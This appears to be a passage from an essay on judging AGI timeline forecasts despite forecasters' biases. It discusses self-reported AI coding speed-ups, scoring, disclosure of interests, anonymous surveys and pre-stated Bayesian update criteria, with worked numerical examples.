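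A reader can sometimes judge a trend without knowing how large the bias in the reports is. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they reported 4 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues think that the staff probably exaggerate. But the reported gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If the staff always report twice the true gain, the true gain also rose twelvefold, from 0.125 to 1.5. To attribute the whole trend to bias, a critic would have to argue that the exaggeration grew, which is a stronger claim than that employees are biased. It is possible, since excitement inside a company can build up.

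Likewise, if an executive moves his forecast for AGI from 2035 to 2030 while his shares and audience stay the same, the change is better evidence than either date, because his stake was the same before and after. The change is weaker evidence if he has just begun to raise money.

### Scores, disclosures and advance criteria

Regular scoring is the most obvious way to replace guesses about bias with measurements, but it takes a lot of questions. Suppose that one forecaster gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 50%. If they answer separate sets of independent questions, each needs to answer nearly 400 before an observer has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Panels such as LEAP could eventually collect enough answers, but a column about the five most famous predictions covers too few.

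The scorer also has to wait until a forecast is due. One forecaster whose prediction appeared in the LessWrong collection *2025 in AI predictions* pointed out that the prediction had not yet expired.

Even perfect scoring of short-term forecasts might not help settle the argument about AGI. As Epoch AI points out, people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think benchmarks are weak evidence about it. This was an important difference between Lifland and Erdil. Scoring would help more if the questions were about what the two sides disagree on, such as how much of a company's research AI does unaided or how many jobs it has taken over. Epoch AI thinks its respondents did worse on such real-world questions partly because they had less good data to work from, so someone would have to collect that data first.

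Disclosing interests takes less effort. In the example, a reader who thinks an expert is equally likely to be neutral or interested should move from 30% to 48% on hearing "soon". If the reader knows which kind of expert is speaking, the new figure should be 63% for a neutral expert or 40% for an interested one. Disclosure can be as simple as a mention in an article. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close and mentions that he has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. His change of mind suits his new interest, but he also cites evidence that readers can weigh for themselves, a tournament in which AI held five of the top ten places.

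A disclosure shows the direction of a bias but not its size. It also works better for money than for social pressure. Forecasters can briefly list their shares, grants, employers and the AGI dates they have publicly predicted. It is much harder to declare that all their friends expect AGI by 2032, or that their department would find such a date embarrassing, although these pressures may be stronger than the financial ones for many people in this debate.

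Anonymous surveys deal with that kind of pressure, because colleagues can't punish an answer they can't trace, but they don't correct a bias that the respondent sincerely shares. The researchers who said 2054 were answering a survey, with no audience to impress, and were still wrong by decades. Anonymity also prevents anyone from building a track record. Organisers could solve this by giving each respondent a permanent code name and scoring their forecasts over many years, while friends and employers saw only the totals.

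AI forecasters have no careers or friendships to protect, but their forecasts of AGI dates could still be inaccurate or biased. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to other kinds of question. AGI dates are a very unusual kind. The companies that train the underlying models also have a large stake in the answer, and the models were trained on writing about AGI by the same people whose biases are in dispute.

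Criteria stated in advance seem more useful for AGI than any of these, because they work even when the main forecast won't come due for decades. A forecaster has to say before an event how much it would change her mind. Suppose that at the end of 2024 she gave AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. She also wrote that AI had a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 if AGI was coming by 2035, and a 3% chance if it wasn't. When the proof arrived, those numbers committed her to a new estimate:

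0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 74%

If no proof had arrived, she would have had to lower her estimate only to 26%, because she had thought a proof unlikely either way. Another forecaster, who considered mathematics a special case, might have written 4% and 3% and would then have moved from 30% to 36%. Both responses would be reasonable, and they couldn't be excuses invented afterwards because both forecasters had written down their numbers beforehand. Without such a record, an observer can't tell the second forecaster from someone who refuses to change his mind.

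A company can commit itself in this way too. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that matched or exceeded those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knows of. The author is sceptical of the forecast and sets out concretely what would have to happen for it to come true, rather than dwelling on Anthropic's motives. Anthropic was forecasting about two years ahead. If Todd's rule for company leaders held over that period, such systems would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031.
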